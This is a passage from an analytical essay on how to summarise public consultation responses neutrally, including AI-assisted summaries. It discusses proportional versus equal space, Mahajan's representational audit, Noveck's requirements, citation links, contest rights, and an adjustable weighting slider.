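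This doesn't always work for summaries. In the example, proportional and equal space are 35 words apart, so no draft can be within 17 words of both. If the groups had 30, 20, 25 and 25 members, the two standards would be five words apart, and a summariser could nearly satisfy both. Compromise is easiest when the groups are similar in size, which is also when the choice between the standards matters least.

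### Six random responses

Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, compared 5,253 English responses to the Canadian consultation on AI with the government's summaries. The responses covered two of the consultation's topics, education and public trust, each of which the government had summarized in six sentences. A program scored each response by how similar its meaning was to that of the closest sentence in the summary. Mahajan then repeated the scoring 2,000 times, each time replacing the summary with six responses drawn at random.

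On education, responses scored 0.514 on average with the official summary and 0.565 with the random ones. On trust, they scored 0.533 and 0.579. The official summaries were therefore about 9% and 8% worse than random selection by this measure. Some of the gap may come from style rather than content, since members of the public probably write comments in similar ways.

Mahajan also reports that the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% and 15.3% of participants. These rates sound worse than they are, because a response counted as excluded if its score was more than one standard deviation below average, and about 16% of any bell-shaped set of scores falls that low. The breakdown by group is more informative. The summaries excluded 88% of the responses in a group labelled "Distrust in technology and oversight" and none of those in "Building public trust in AI". Mahajan concludes that exclusion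 is concentrated among dissenters. That is broadly right for these topics, but the summaries excluded only 0.7% of the responses in a group labelled "Scepticism towards AI in education".

Mahajan acknowledges that six random responses would be a poor document for a minister because they would not form a coherent whole. An official could reasonably accept a somewhat less representative text that a minister can use. Patten's account of neutrality allows this, since he treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. But the official should then defend the summary as more useful, not more neutral.

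Mahajan has published a tool that shows officials which groups of responses a draft misses, so that they can revise it. But officials may start writing to raise the similarity score, which they could do by copying contributors' phrases without explaining their views any better. Dai and Xiao warn that systems learn to exploit a measure's quirks when it becomes the only target, and they recommend keeping several competing measures.

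### Showing readers the choices

If nobody can rank the remaining drafts, a summariser can show readers the choices behind them. Noveck's essay for Reboot Democracy sets five requirements for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Their summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve plurality and disagreement, let readers trace claims to the evidence, and be open to challenge by the people they represent. There should also be a clear connection between what officials hear and what they decide.

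The one-sentence summary "Contributors want assisted dying because people should control their own death" fails the requirements on fidelity and disagreement. The two longer summaries of the hundred statements both meet these fairly well, and organisers could add sources and a complaints procedure to either. Much like the partial ranking, the requirements rule out bad summaries but give no basis for choosing between the better ones. None of them determines how much space each view should get. The last requirement is about how officials use a summary, and Noveck warns that consultation with no link to action breeds cynicism.

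The easiest practice is to state the rule behind the summary, for example "Each view gets space in proportion to the number of people who hold it, and conditional supporters count as supporters." Readers can then check whether the summariser followed the rule. Stating it doesn't remove the summary's lean, however, and readers may not correct for it. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which a biased model could influence people's political decisions even when they knew it was biased.

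If each sentence in the summary linked to the statements behind it, a reader who doubts "ten worry about pressure" could see that all ten had made a prediction. Links from each statement to the sentence that covers it would reveal omissions, such as the five people in group B if no sentence covered their statements. Mahajan measures both how many of the participants' ideas reach the summary and how many of the summary's ideas come from participants. Publishing the statements reduces privacy, especially when people write about how a relative died.

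Few readers are likely to follow the links. "Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia" (Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues, 2020) reported about one click on a reference for every 300 page views on English Wikipedia over a month. Readers of a consultation report may be more motivated, particularly if they took part or campaign on the issue. Links can still be useful when few people follow them, because one person who finds a wrong count can tell everyone else. At the Wikipedia rate, 10,000 views would produce about 33 clicks.

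A right to contest the summary would give people who object to it a way to respond. Officials could correct misstatements of what people said and print objections to framing beside the relevant sentence, such as a note that some opponents object to the phrase "only a minority". Handling these complaints would take staff time. If 1% of the people who sent the 50,000 responses to the British water review complained, officials would have 500 complaints to answer, and an organised campaign could send many more.

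Publishing several summaries under different rules would show a minister how much the summary depends on the rule. But three rules for space, two ways of counting group B and two choices of which side comes first already make 12 versions. A minister who reads only one might pick the most convenient, as campaigners on both sides did with the Scottish figures.

An interactive summary could instead let readers set the weights. Suppose a slider, t, runs from 0 for proportional space to 1 for equal space:

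```
words for a group = (1 − t) × number of contributors + t × 25
```

Group D's share would rise from 10 words to 25 as t increased, while the supporters' combined share would fall from 65 to 50. Curious readers could learn a lot from moving the slider, but a minister who wants the bill to pass could leave it at 0. The summary would then reflect the reader's preference, which amounts to reflective neutrality. The slider would also blur responsibility, because if the minister missed group D's warning, the officials could say that the minister had chosen the setting.

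### Who designs the options?

One objection is that this only moves the choice to whoever designs the options. The slider runs between headcount and equal space, so no setting accounts for how strongly people feel. Accounting for that would help groups C and D at the expense of group A. The designer also chose the four groups and the slider's starting position, which many readers will probably leave unchanged. Even if a fair rule determined who the designer was, someone would have to choose that rule. The legal scholar Michael Perry, whom Iwasa quotes, argues more generally that "There is no neutral justification for neutral political justification."

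Patten answers part of this well by pointing out that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. In one of his examples, the United States stays out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep its friendship with Sweden. Its reason favours Sweden, but it can still treat Denmark and Norway alike. In the same way, an official might give every reason equal space because the committee wants to find gaps in the bill. Someone who thinks consultations should measure support will reject that purpose, but the official can still apply the rule evenly to supporters and opponents.

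An official could still choose an even-handed rule because of the result it would produce, so readers would need to know who chose the rule, when, and which alternatives were rejected.

Moving the choice can still be worthwhile. A summariser who decides sentence by sentence can favour one side in dozens of small, hard-to-find ways, while a designer who publishes a rule or a set of options makes fewer choices, and critics can examine each of them. Group D could point out that the slider ignores intensity and ask for a third setting. This would help only if the right to contest covered the design as well as the wording, and if someone with the power to change the slider had to respond.
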